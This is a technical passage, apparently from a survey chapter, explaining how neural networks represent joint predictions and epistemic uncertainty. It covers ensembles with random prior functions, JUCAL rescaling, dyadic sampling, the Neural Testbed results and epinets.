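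Kristiadi and colleagues found a weakness in the approximation far from the data. Networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or a straight-line function of their input, become linear in the input far enough from the data, and the approximation's standard deviation also grows linearly. A search for the highest value of an unknown function can then keep moving further away, because both the prediction and its uncertainty may keep increasing. For joint predictions, the covariance formula implies that the derivatives in $J$ eventually all grow in proportion along a line leading away from the data, so the correlation between two distant points on the line approaches 1. Under the approximation, one noiseless observation far out then nearly determines the function along the whole line, which is reasonable only if the true function is also linear there.

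### Evidential networks

An *evidential network* is meant to express epistemic uncertainty in a single pass, without sampling weights or training several networks. Aldomà and colleagues class it among methods that represent a distribution over predicted distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network might output the two parameters of a beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about the probability of "yes" at that input.

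For two outcomes at one input, this is enough, as long as one assumes that both have the same unknown probability. If the beta distribution is uniform, two people labelling the same drawing both answer "yes" with a probability of 1/3, as with the coin of unknown bias. For two different drawings, the network outputs two separate beta distributions, and nothing connects them. If both are uniform, the probability of two "yes" answers could be:

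- 1/3, if the two unknown probabilities are always equal
- 1/4, if they are independent
- 1/6, if they always add up to 1

All three are compatible with the same network output. Choosing between them requires an added assumption about how inputs are related, such as a kernel. The easiest assumption is independence, which gives the product prediction for any set of different inputs. Maps that give only a mean and a variance for each pixel also leave out how the pixels are related.

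### Rescaling an ensemble with JUCAL

Members often disagree by the wrong amount, since their disagreement depends on choices such as the learning rate or whether each member trains on a different resample of the data. *JUCAL*, a method from February 2026, corrects the aleatoric and epistemic parts of a trained ensemble separately. It works on the *logits*, the scores that a network's final step, the softmax function, converts to probabilities. If $f_m(x)$ are the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is their average, the adjusted prediction is

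$$\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,[f_m(x) - \bar f(x)]}{c_1}\right).$$

Raising $c_1$ makes every member less confident, which mainly increases the aleatoric part. Raising $c_2$ makes the members' predictions differ more, which mainly increases the epistemic part. The method tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out examples. Ordinary *temperature scaling* of an ensemble applies a single constant to the averaged prediction, so it can't make a model more confident on familiar inputs and less confident on unfamiliar ones at the same time.

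The main experiments used ensembles of five and fifty language models, fine-tuned on six text classification tasks with either all or a tenth of each task's training data. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, *JUCAL* reduced log loss by up to 15% and the size of the sets needed to contain the right label by up to 20%. Five-member ensembles calibrated with its two constants did better than fifty-member ensembles with ordinary temperature scaling on most of the datasets, and needed about a tenth of the computation to run. With more training data, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of the fifty-member ensembles fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. This is some evidence that the two estimates measure what they are meant to.

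None of this tests dependence between inputs, because every score takes one input at a time. The scores include log loss, accuracy, calibration error, set size and how well the model ranks its own uncertainty. Shuffling the members separately at each input, so that member 3's output for one text became member 5's, would leave the fitted constants and every score unchanged, because the formula treats the members symmetrically. But it could change the joint prediction substantially. For the two members that give 0.9 and 0.1 at both of two inputs, swapping their outputs at one input changes the probability of two occurrences from 0.41 to 0.09.

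Changing $c_2$ can also leave the log loss on single predictions unchanged. Those two members have opposite log-odds, so their average stays at 0.5 whatever $c_2$ is. With $c_1 = 1$, the probability of two occurrences is 0.25 for $c_2 = 0$, 0.41 for $c_2 = 1$ and 0.49 for $c_2 = 2$, but the log loss for one outcome is 0.693 nats in all three cases. The method has to learn $c_2$ from other inputs, where the members' log-odds do not cancel. If the members give 0.9 and 0.5, the averaged prediction falls from 0.75 to 0.70 to 0.61 as $c_2$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2. A $c_2$ that makes such averages accurate may well also bring the dependence closer to the truth, but the procedure does not check this.

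One could instead choose the constants by joint log loss on pairs of related texts, or on two people's labels for the same text. That would measure dependence directly and reveal the shuffling, but the constants still couldn't undo it. They multiply the covariance of the members' logits by the same factor, $(c_2/c_1)^2$, for every pair of inputs, so they can strengthen or weaken the dependence overall but leave every correlation between the original ensemble's logits unchanged.

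## How joint predictions are measured and what the benchmarks found

Scoring *JUCAL*'s constants on pairs of texts would take only a small change to the usual log loss. The same change works for longer batches and for any method that can supply several networks. Draw $M$ networks $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ from the model, which may be ensemble members, dropout masks or weights sampled from an approximate posterior. For a batch of $n$ test outcomes (most papers on this topic write $\tau$ for $n$), the joint log loss is then approximately

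$$-\ln\left[\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_m)\right].$$

With a single network there is nothing to average, and the joint log loss is just the sum of the $n$ single ones.

Estimating the probability of a long batch of outcomes accurately requires sampling many networks. For the coin of unknown bias, 1,000 random draws of the bias estimate the probability of ten heads in a row with a standard error of about 7% of the true value. For a thousand heads in a row, the standard error is about 71%, because almost all of the estimate comes from the few draws closest to 1. Because the score uses the logarithm of the estimate, random error also makes the score worse on average when too few networks are sampled. The benchmarks below mostly use batches of five or ten outcomes.

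Researchers who generate their own data can also subtract from the model's log loss the log loss of someone who knows the process behind the labels. The difference, averaged over many problems, is a KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}_n$. Even exact Bayesian inference can't bring it to zero, because a finite training set doesn't reveal the whole process. For a single network, $\mathrm{KL}_n$ is exactly $n$ times $\mathrm{KL}_1$ if the test inputs are independent draws, since the labels are independent given the process. If a model's $\mathrm{KL}_n$ is below $n\,\mathrm{KL}_1$, the dependence in its predictions has lowered its joint loss.

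### Why random batches reveal so little

Scoring joint predictions on a small random batch of test examples works when the inputs are simple. When they are complicated, the labels in the batch are almost independent, so a model that ignores dependence incurs almost no extra loss. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* with a bag of coins. Each coin has its own bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each toss uses a coin picked at random from the bag. A forecaster who predicts 50:50 for every toss and multiplies the probabilities gets the joint prediction wrong only if some coin is tossed more than once. With 1,000 coins and ten tosses, the chance of that is 4.4%. They prove that for $n$ tosses, the forecaster's excess loss is at most of the order of $n^3$ divided by the number of coins.

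Inputs to a neural network rarely repeat exactly, and similar inputs also become rare as the number of dimensions grows. In logistic regression with unknown weights, the label depends on a weighted sum of the input's features. Two random inputs with 100 features are nearly at right angles, so their weighted sums typically have a correlation of only about 0.1. If the labels contain almost no noise, that correlation makes the two labels match 53% of the time instead of 50%. For ten random inputs, the exact joint prediction then has a log loss only about 0.09 nats lower than the 6.93 nats from multiplying the single predictions.

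Larger batches help too slowly to be practical. Osband and colleagues ran a logistic regression experiment with ten features and no training data, comparing the exact prediction with one that gives every label a probability of one half. Even with 10,000 inputs per batch, the exact prediction's KL divergence was more than half of the other's.

### Two anchor inputs

The remedy is *dyadic sampling*, which draws two *anchor* inputs at random and fills each of the ten places in the batch with one of the two, again at random. Most batches then contain several copies of each anchor. For logistic regression with almost noiseless labels, the product of the single predictions still has a loss of 6.93 nats on ten labels, but the loss of the exact joint prediction falls to about 1.4 nats, whatever the number of features.

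The bag of coins shows why one anchor is too few. Suppose a second forecaster mistakenly believes that all the coins share one unknown bias. With ten tosses from a bag of 1,000 coins, the two forecasters' excess losses over the exact joint prediction, in nats, are:

| Coins used for the ten tosses | Forecaster who treats tosses as independent | Forecaster who thinks all coins share one bias |
|---|---|---|
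| Picked at random each time | 0.003 | 0.52 |
| One coin | 1.08 | 0 |
| Two coins | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Random picks hardly penalise the first forecaster, and a single coin gives the second a perfect score. Only the two-coin test penalises both heavily.

Tests with two anchors can miss dependencies among three or more labels. For example, three inputs might have unknown but fixed yes-or-no labels, where the third is "yes" exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the labels are independent, but together they determine the third, so a test with two anchors can't detect whether a model has missed this relationship. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do very well on dyadic batches and very badly on large ordinary ones. They argue that this is unlikely in most problems, and show that it is not a concern for Gaussian processes, whose joint distribution is determined by the means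 and the covariances of pairs.

A model could also exploit the exact repeats by attaching a random number to each distinct image, so that its predictions for identical copies vary together while its predictions for two nearly identical photographs remain independent. It would then score well on dyadic batches without having learned anything about which images resemble each other. In their work on epistemic neural networks, Osband and colleagues address this by replacing the copies with randomly altered versions of each anchor image. The random numbers are then useless, because each altered version gets a different one. This test still only requires a model to recognise slight variations of the same photograph, which is easier than determining how two different photographs in an unfamiliar style are related.

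Real datasets add another difficulty because they usually have one label per image, and the test copies that label along with the image. If people are evenly split over whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, the dataset records one answer and the batch repeats it. The fixed coin's table then scores better than the fair coin's table, even though the fair coin's table is the right one. Osband and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that networks reach high accuracy on their datasets, which would be impossible if the labels were very random. This argument is convincing for handwritten digits but less so for wine-quality ratings, which are also among their datasets.

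### The Neural Testbed

The best-known comparison of joint predictions is the Neural Testbed, which Osband and colleagues first released in 2021. It creates two-class problems from random neural networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled examples, at one of three noise levels, and then predicts labels for 1,000 random batches of ten points. Each setting has ten random problems. With only two input dimensions, ten random points are often close enough together to have related labels, so the original version doesn't need anchors.

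The researchers tuned every method to minimise $\mathrm{KL}_1 + \mathrm{KL}_{10}/10$, so none of them had to compete with settings chosen for single predictions alone. Besides methods already described, they tested *hypermodels*, which turn a random vector into the weights of a network, and *stochastic gradient MCMC*, which wanders through weight space and, given enough time, visits weights as often as the posterior says it should. They also tested an ensemble with prior functions, which are fixed random networks added to the trainable members. The average results were:

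| Method | Calibration error | $\mathrm{KL}_1$ | $\mathrm{KL}_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

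The methods are almost indistinguishable when judged one prediction at a time, and their accuracies are all between 79.0% and 79.6%. The last three do much better than the rest when judged on ten labels together, though they have the three highest calibration errors. The differences in calibration error are small, but the single network has the lowest, so someone choosing by that measure would have picked it.

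The single network's $\mathrm{KL}_{10}$ should be ten times its $\mathrm{KL}_1$, or 1.29. The reported value is 1.367, which is 0.08 higher and gives a rough idea of the error in these estimates. The ensemble, dropout and Bayes by backprop all have a $\mathrm{KL}_{10}$ slightly above ten times their $\mathrm{KL}_1$, so there is no sign that the dependence in their predictions helped. By the same calculation, dependence lowered $\mathrm{KL}_{10}$ by about 0.27 nats for both the ensemble with prior functions and stochastic gradient MCMC.

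The comparison in the table somewhat favors the ensemble with prior functions, because the researchers drew its prior functions from the exact process that generated the data, an advantage nobody has on a real problem. Stochastic gradient MCMC needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods. The researchers allowed up to 100 members when tuning plain ensembles and saw no clear gain beyond ten, so a lack of members doesn't explain why plain ensembles failed.

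In the two-dimensional problems, prior functions made a significant difference only with about 30 training examples or fewer. The training set size beyond which they stop mattering depends on the input dimension. The 2022 paper on dyadic sampling extended the Testbed to 100 input dimensions and up to 100,000 training examples. On random batches, the joint scores added no information about the methods beyond what the marginal scores provided. Dyadic batches again produced clear differences between the methods' joint scores, and prior functions helped with much larger training sets than in two dimensions.

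The rankings on joint predictions also remained stable when Osband and colleagues changed the width and activation function of the networks that generated the data. Rankings on single predictions were less stable and sometimes reversed. Joint scores, unlike marginal ones, also correlated with good performance in a sequential decision task.

Osband and colleagues also tested the same seven methods on ten real datasets, including Fisher's irises, handwritten characters and the CIFAR-10 photographs. After tuning on each dataset, no method was significantly better than the single network at single predictions, but their dyadic scores differed widely. The correlation between a method's dyadic score on the Testbed and on the real data was 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.99, and it remained high when they used only the full training sets. This is good evidence that the Testbed results extend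 beyond synthetic data. However, the correlation is based on seven methods, all using small networks, and the researchers deliberately left out ImageNet and language modelling.

### Swapping in another model's marginals

Wang and colleagues had found the same problem with random batches in regression. When they computed joint log-likelihoods for random batches of five points, the scores depended almost entirely on the marginals, because random points are nearly uncorrelated and differences between methods in the predicted means and variances outweigh the effect of the correlations.

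Their *cross-normalised likelihood* takes the marginals out of the comparison. One model serves as the reference and provides every method's means $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and standard deviations, which form the diagonal matrix $S_{\text{ref}}$. The method under test provides only its correlation matrix $C$, and its score is

$$\ln \mathcal{N}\big(y \mid \mu_{\text{ref}},\; S_{\text{ref}}\, C\, S_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

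Each batch consists of five points that are strongly correlated under the reference model. Each method serves as the reference in turn, so that none has a permanent advantage, and the final score is the average across references. Wang and colleagues prove that a higher expected score means more accurate correlations if the reference marginals are close to the truth. The guarantee weakens when the reference marginals are poor, but in practice the ranking of the methods changed little from one reference to another.

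They also tested the correlations on a practical task, *transductive active learning*. The test inputs are known in advance, and the learner chooses which other examples to have labelled in order to predict well at those inputs. For a normal joint prediction, the information that the label at $x$ gives about the function at a test input is

$$-\tfrac12 \ln(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. A learner with wrong correlations pays for labels that don't help. To separate the choice of labels from the quality of the final predictions, Wang and colleagues used one fixed model for the predictions and let each method choose the labels. On synthetic data, where they knew the true correlations, performance on this task had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of a method's correlations. In ordinary active learning, which chooses the most uncertain inputs, performance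 appeared unrelated to the accuracy of the variances.

The main comparison used eight standard regression datasets from the UCI repository. The methods began with 20% of each dataset and, in the active learning task, bought labels until they had 30%. The table gives average ranks, where 0 is the best and 6 the worst:

| Method | Cross-normalised likelihood | Choosing labels, judged by log-likelihood | Choosing labels, judged by squared error |
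|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.82 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Ensemble of 100 networks | 1.91 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Functional Bayesian network | 2.28 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Variational, with some weight correlations | 3.88 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Bayes by backprop | 4.36 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Dropout | 4.73 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior, ranked first in every column. The functional network, which puts its prior on functions instead of weights, came close to it on the practical task. Dropout had the worst correlations overall despite good marginal likelihoods, but it was not last at choosing labels. The ensemble ranked second on likelihood but fourth or fifth on the task that the likelihood is supposed to predict. Ranks can make small gaps look large. On the Concrete dataset, the average score was −3.336 for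 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, −3.340 for the ensemble and −3.615 for dropout.

### Why ensembles did well in one comparison and badly in the other

An ensemble nearly matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Wang and colleagues' study but was no better than a single network on the Testbed. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues did not include a single network or any other model with all correlations set to zero, so the ensemble's second place out of seven doesn't show that it beats such a model. But they found the ensemble well ahead of dropout and Bayes by backprop, whereas all three were level on the Testbed. That difference still needs explaining.

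Both studies allowed ensembles of up to 100 members, so ensemble size does not explain the difference in their results. Tuning probably does not explain it either. The Testbed tuned its ensembles partly on joint predictions, while Wang and colleagues tuned theirs on single predictions, which should have favoured the Testbed's ensembles.

The amount of data probably matters somewhat. The Testbed's average includes problems with one, three or ten training examples, where plain members can agree without support from the data. Wang and colleagues' smallest training sets had dozens of examples, but each example had several features, so they don't necessarily constrain predictions more than 30 examples do in two dimensions. Osband and colleagues found large differences in joint scores even with the full training sets of their real datasets, so a shortage of data can't explain everything.

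The difference between the metrics is a more likely cause. In the earlier example, two members give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so together they put the probability of two occurrences at 0.41. Two members that give 0.55 and 0.45 have the same average, and their predictions for two copies of an input are also perfectly correlated. But they put the probability of two occurrences at 0.2525, almost the same as the 0.25 from multiplying the average prediction by itself.

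Copies of one input are perfectly correlated in every model, so they test how much the ensemble members disagree. The cross-normalised likelihood replaces each method's variances and mainly tests whether the correlations across different inputs are right. An ensemble with the right correlations but far too little disagreement could do well on the cross-normalised likelihood and badly on copies of one input.

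Plots of individual members on the Testbed fit this explanation. The boundary between the two classes was nearly the same across plain members but varied across members with prior functions. But the explanation is incomplete. The original Testbed used nearby points, not exact copies, and outcome noise enters the correlations in the regression study, so the size of the disagreement still matters somewhat there. The type of task may matter too, since a precise measurement gives much more information about the underlying function than a yes-or-no label.

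One could check this by scaling the ensemble members' disagreement by a constant, as *JUCAL* does, and scoring the same ensembles with both metrics. If too little disagreement is the problem, increasing it should improve the Testbed score considerably and the cross-normalised rank much less.

### The Laplace approximation on the Testbed

Kristiadi and colleagues tried the linearised Laplace approximation on seven of the Testbed's two-dimensional problems in 2023. They scaled the KL divergence so that a uniform guess scores 1:

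| Method | Scaled KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.391 | 91.6% |
| Ensemble | 0.381 | 91.6% |
| Laplace, tuned during training | 0.567 | 91.6% |
| Laplace, added after training | 0.643 | 91.5% |

The researchers had expected the approximation to do at least as well as the network it starts from, and they call the result surprising and preliminary. The result may have little to do with dependence, since they computed class probabilities with the *probit approximation*, which gives only marginal predictions. It shrinks the network's output at each input according to the variance there. They report that other prediction methods gave comparable results, but they don't say how many labels the score covers at once.

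The shortcut could also explain why the score got worse while accuracy stayed the same. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 98.2% (log-odds of 4). If the approximation puts the variance of the log-odds at 20, the probability falls to 79% and the log loss rises from 0.02 to 0.23 nats, but the predicted class doesn't change. On problems with little noise, variances that are too large would therefore push the score towards that of a uniform guess. In the same paper, the approximation did well on small regression problems, which don't need this conversion. The result is therefore a reason to check how an implementation makes its predictions, but only weak evidence about the covariances themselves.

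### Updating on new labels without retraining

A joint prediction also implies how a model should respond to new labels, and this can be tested. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, take a trained model and a few new labelled examples, and update the model's predictions using Bayes' rule, without retraining. They weight each sampled network in proportion to the probability it assigned to the new labels, then take the weighted average of the networks' predictions. If the sampled networks represent the posterior well, this should work about as well as retraining with the new examples.

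They tried it on handwritten digits, using 10,000 dropout masks that stayed the same across inputs. Starting with 20 labelled images, they repeatedly compared the effect of five additional labels under both procedures. In one series the images were random. In the other, an algorithm had picked the most informative ones, so that 70 labels were enough for 90% accuracy. The average changes, relative to ignoring the five labels, were:

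| Five new labels | Log loss, reweighting | Log loss, retraining | Accuracy, reweighting | Accuracy, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.00 | −0.075 | 0.0% | +1.8% |
| Informative images | +0.16 | −0.062 | −5.7% | +2.0% |

Reweighting didn't help with random images and hurt performance with informative ones, where a good joint prediction should have helped most. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that simple sampling doesn't work with so many parameters. The $\ln M$ limit also suggests this. Five labels with ten possible values each can carry up to 11.5 nats of information, but 10,000 masks can represent at most 9.2. If the labels are surprising, a few masks that happen to fit them get nearly all the weight, and the prediction loses the benefit of averaging. Kirsch and colleagues also point out that an ensemble of five or ten members would reach its limit even sooner. Their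 experiment covers one dataset and one method, and they present it as a first attempt.

Critics of dyadic sampling argue that it only tests whether a model can update on two examples at a time. They would rather duplicate a dataset, or let a learner pick the same example repeatedly, and see whether it wastes its budget on copies. This is closer to how people would use the predictions, but it is slower, and the result depends on the quality of both the joint predictions and the algorithm that picks the examples.

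Kirsch and colleagues also defend marginal scores. They argue that marginal log loss is the right measure of performance for a model that stays fixed after training, and that joint log loss matters for models that keep learning. This is right when someone uses each prediction separately, but the uncertainty in a total or count also depends on how the prediction errors are related, even if the model never changes.

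### Joint scores in 2025 and 2026

These comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involve small networks, so they are better evidence about the methods than about current systems. More recent work uses some of the same measures. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which is about choosing examples to label, evaluates its uncertainty estimates with dyadic batches of ten. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) reports both the joint log loss of a whole validation set and the average of the single log losses.

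Several recent papers on sampling the posterior of a neural network still use a marginal score, the *log pointwise predictive density*. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) and *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) use it to judge their uncertainty estimates. This score is the average marginal log loss with the sign reversed, so it doesn't measure dependence between predictions. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) also uses it, but warns that a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the samples represent the posterior over functions faithfully. A joint score would be a natural addition and would take little extra computation on the existing test examples, because the researchers already compute every network's probability for every test label. They would only have to multiply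 each network's probabilities together before averaging across networks.

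## Adding random prior functions and a shared random input

On the Neural Testbed, adding prior functions to an ensemble made its joint predictions much better and left its single predictions about the same. The prior functions help by making the members differ away from the training data. Training alone doesn't do this, because it only pushes every member towards the same labels.

Linear regression is the extreme case. Squared error with a penalty on large weights has only one minimum, so every member ends up with the same weights wherever it started, as Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the members of an ensemble do differ somewhat. But this disagreement is a by-product of the starting weights and the optimiser, and there is no particular reason for it to be the right size.

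*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a program that learns by trial and error and has not yet earned any reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the program has never visited. *Bootstrapping*, which trains each member on a different random resample of the data, doesn't help, because any resample of zeros is all zeros. Likewise, no resample of the system's 1,000 failure-free trials contains a failure, so members that only fit the observed frequency all estimate a failure rate of zero.

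### A fixed random function for each member

The remedy in the 2018 paper is to give member $k$ its own random network $p_k$, whose weights never change, and to predict with the sum

$$f_k(x) = g_{\theta_k}(x) + p_k(x).$$

Training changes only $g_{\theta_k}$, but the sum has to fit the labels, so $g_{\theta_k}$ learns to cancel $p_k$ near the training data. Elsewhere the cancellation is incomplete, and the members keep some of their original differences. How much they keep depends on how far the learned cancellation generalises.

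In a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, this procedure can produce exact samples from the posterior. Let $X$ contain the training inputs, $\tau^2$ be the noise variance and $\sigma_0^2$ the prior variance of each weight. The posterior covariance of the weights is

$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{X^\top X}{\tau^2} + \frac{I}{\sigma_0^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

Each member gets a random linear function from the prior and its own copy of the labels, with fresh noise of variance $\tau^2$ added. With a suitable weight penalty, the members' weights average to the posterior mean, and their covariance is

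$$\Sigma\,\frac{X^\top X}{\tau^2}\,\Sigma \;+\; \Sigma\,\frac{I}{\sigma_0^2}\,\Sigma \;=\; \Sigma.$$

The first term comes from the label noise and the second from the prior functions. The earlier model with two features shows what each contributes. Both features equal 1 in all 99 training examples, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. With an unlimited number of members, the ensemble gives:

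| What differs between members | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, 0) | Correlation of (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Label noise | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| Prior functions | 0.00005 | 0.500 | −1.00 |
| Both | 0.010 | 0.503 | −0.99 |

The last row matches the exact posterior. Label noise alone gives the right uncertainty at inputs like the training data but far too little elsewhere, and the correlation has the wrong sign. Prior functions alone give nearly the right uncertainty at (1, 0) but understate it by a factor of about 200 at (1, 1).

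In a linear model, pulling each ensemble member's weights towards its own random values has the same effect as adding a random function. In deep networks the two methods differ. Osband and colleagues compared them on a task where only one sequence of $N$ moves earns a reward, each move along it carries a small penalty, and finding it by moving at random would take on the order of $2^N$ attempts. With ensembles of 20 networks and $N$ from 5 to 60, only the method with added functions worked well for large $N$, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. The researchers suggest that pulling a huge number of weights towards set values does little to control the network's output.

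### When bootstrapping helps

Label noise and resampling do the same job, which is to make members disagree about what noisy data imply. Dwaracherla and colleagues asked whether that is worth doing once an ensemble has prior functions. In the linear model, prior functions alone give a covariance proportional to $\Sigma^2$ instead of $\Sigma$. Making the functions larger increases the disagreement, but by the same factor in every direction. The researchers prove that if such an ensemble has the right mean, its expected KL divergence from the exact posterior after $T$ examples is at least

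$$\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\frac{1 + T\bar\gamma}{1 + T\gamma_i}.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the average ratio of signal variance to noise variance along direction $i$, and $\bar\gamma$ is the mean of the $\gamma_i$. The bound is zero if the ratios are all equal. In the two-feature example the ratios are 2 and 0, so the bound is 1.96 nats. The best single scale for that example multiplies the prior functions' variance by 100. The variance at (1, 1) is then half what it should be, and the variance at (1, 0) is about 100 times too large.

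Even when the ratios are equal, the right scale for the prior functions grows with the amount of training data, so prior functions used alone need retuning for each dataset. This fits the results on Testbed problems with 100 input dimensions, where the ensembles had 100 members. Bootstrapping added nothing when the researchers tuned every method separately for each problem, but it gave the best joint predictions when each method used one setting for all problems. On single predictions, none of the ensembles was distinguishable from a single network under either kind of tuning.

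They then made the noise uneven by flipping a quarter of the training labels in one of the two classes. For bootstrapping, they randomly assigned each example a weight of 0 or 2 for each member before training. Over 100 random seeds, bootstrapping significantly improved joint predictions but not single ones.

Results on the CIFAR-10 photographs followed the same pattern. With ten members and training sets of 10 to 50,000 images, prior functions improved joint predictions and bootstrapping added nothing. Dropping half of the examples for each member made both joint and single predictions worse, probably because the labels contain almost no noise to imitate and each member loses half of its data. After the researchers relabelled a quarter of the images in five classes as belonging to the other five, prior functions hardly helped, but dropping 10% or 25% of the examples for each member helped.

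### Epistemic neural networks

Training and running 100 networks is expensive. An *epistemic neural network* can represent many functions with one set of weights, because it takes a second input. It has the form $f_\theta(x, z)$, where $z$ is an *epistemic index*, a random draw from a fixed distribution $P_Z$. Each value of $z$ selects one function of $x$. For classification, the joint prediction is

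$$\hat P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int P_Z(dz) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_i, z)\big)_{y_i}.$$

To get the joint prediction, one holds $z$ fixed, multiplies the probabilities across inputs, and then averages over $z$. In an ordinary ensemble, $z$ is the member's number, and in dropout it is the mask. Drawing a new $z$ for each input would give the product prediction, as it does with masks.

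For the drawing that may be a rabbit or a duck, let $z$ be a single normal random number. A network that gives "rabbit" probability 0.5 for every $z$ produces the fair coin's table. A network that gives "rabbit" probability 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative produces the fixed coin's table.

Osband and colleagues prove that this form can express any distribution over a network's weights, as well as uncertainty that no such distribution can express. For example, adding a term $cz$ to the linear network $\theta^\top x$ moves the predictions at all inputs up or down together, which no choice of $\theta$ could do.

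### The epinet

The *epinet* is a small network that adds an epistemic index to an existing classifier. The full model is

$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)],\, z\big) + \sigma^P\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)],\, z\big),$$

and it makes a prediction in these steps:

1. The *base network*, an ordinary classifier, computes its logits $\mu(x)$ and passes on some of its internal features $\phi(x)$, typically the last hidden layer.
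2. The *stopped gradient*, written $\mathrm{sg}$, makes training treat those features as fixed numbers, so errors in the epinet can't reshape them. Osband and colleagues found that this made good results on new data more reliable.
3. The *learnable part* $\sigma^L$ takes the features and $z$, produces a matrix with one row for each component of $z$ and one column for each class, and multiplies it by $z$ to get an adjustment to each logit. These adjustments are close to zero before training.
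4. The *prior network* $\sigma^P$ makes further adjustments using random weights that never change.
5. The softmax function converts the sum to class probabilities.

The base network doesn't depend on $z$, so it needs to run only once per image. Each extra draw of $z$ needs only another pass through the small networks.

In the training loop Osband and colleagues describe, each step draws a batch of labelled examples and several values of $z$. It computes the log loss of each example under each $z$, adds a penalty on large weights, and adjusts the trainable weights to reduce the total. The base network can be trained at the same time or kept frozen.

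### How a loss on single labels can produce joint predictions

This loss never looks at two labels together, so it may seem odd that the result is a good joint prediction. Part of the answer is the order of the logarithm and the average. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\ln p(y \mid x, z)\big], \quad\text{not}\quad -\ln \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

Suppose the training data contain the same drawing twice, once labelled "rabbit" and once "duck". If every $z$ gives each label probability 0.5, both expressions average 0.693 nats. If half of the $z$ values give "rabbit" probability 1 and the rest give "duck" probability 1, the second expression still averages 0.693 nats, but the training loss is infinite because each function gives one of the two labels probability 0. The training loss therefore stops the network from using $z$ to represent randomness that is visible in the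 data.

The loss doesn't reward disagreement either. Log loss is convex in the logits, so replacing all the functions by their average would never increase it. Without the prior network, the best solution could ignore $z$. The disagreement comes from the prior network, and training removes it only where the labels require it, since the weight penalty discourages larger adjustments than necessary. The remaining disagreement makes predictions at different inputs dependent, because they all use the same $z$. Whether this dependence is accurate depends on the choice of prior network and on how the learnable part generalises, and the loss does not measure that accuracy.

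### The linear-Gaussian theorem

Osband and colleagues prove that the procedure can give the right answer in the linear model. The base network is $\zeta^\top x$, the learnable part is $z^\top \eta x$, and the prior network is $\sigma_0 z^\top P_0 x$, where each column of $P_0$ is a random vector of length 1. The index $z$ has $D_Z$ independent standard normal components. Each of the $N$ training examples also has its own random vector $c_i$ of length 1, and the loss for example $i$ is

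$$\big(f(x_i, z) - y_i - \tau c_i^\top z\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\|\zeta\|^2 + \|\eta\|^2\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{N\sigma_0^2}.$$

The term $\tau c_i^\top z$ acts as label noise. For a random $z$, it shifts the label by a normally distributed amount with variance $\tau^2$. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the shifts are almost independent across examples.

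Minimising the loss makes $\zeta$ equal to the exact posterior mean for any $D_Z$. The part of the weights that varies with $z$ is $z^\top W$, where

$$W = \left(\frac1\tau \sum_i c_i x_i^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma_0} P_0\right)\Sigma.$$

Its covariance is $W^\top W$. Multiplying this out gives the same two terms as for the ensemble, plus cross terms containing products of different random vectors. Those products go to zero as $D_Z$ grows, which leaves $\Sigma$. The trained epinet's distribution over functions therefore converges to the exact posterior, as the theorem states.

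With many training examples, an epinet whose index has dimension $D_Z$ estimates the variance of a single weight with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/D_Z}$, or 26% when $D_Z = 30$. An ensemble of 31 exact posterior samples would estimate the variance about as well, so in the linear model the epinet's main advantage over an ensemble is that it needs less computation.

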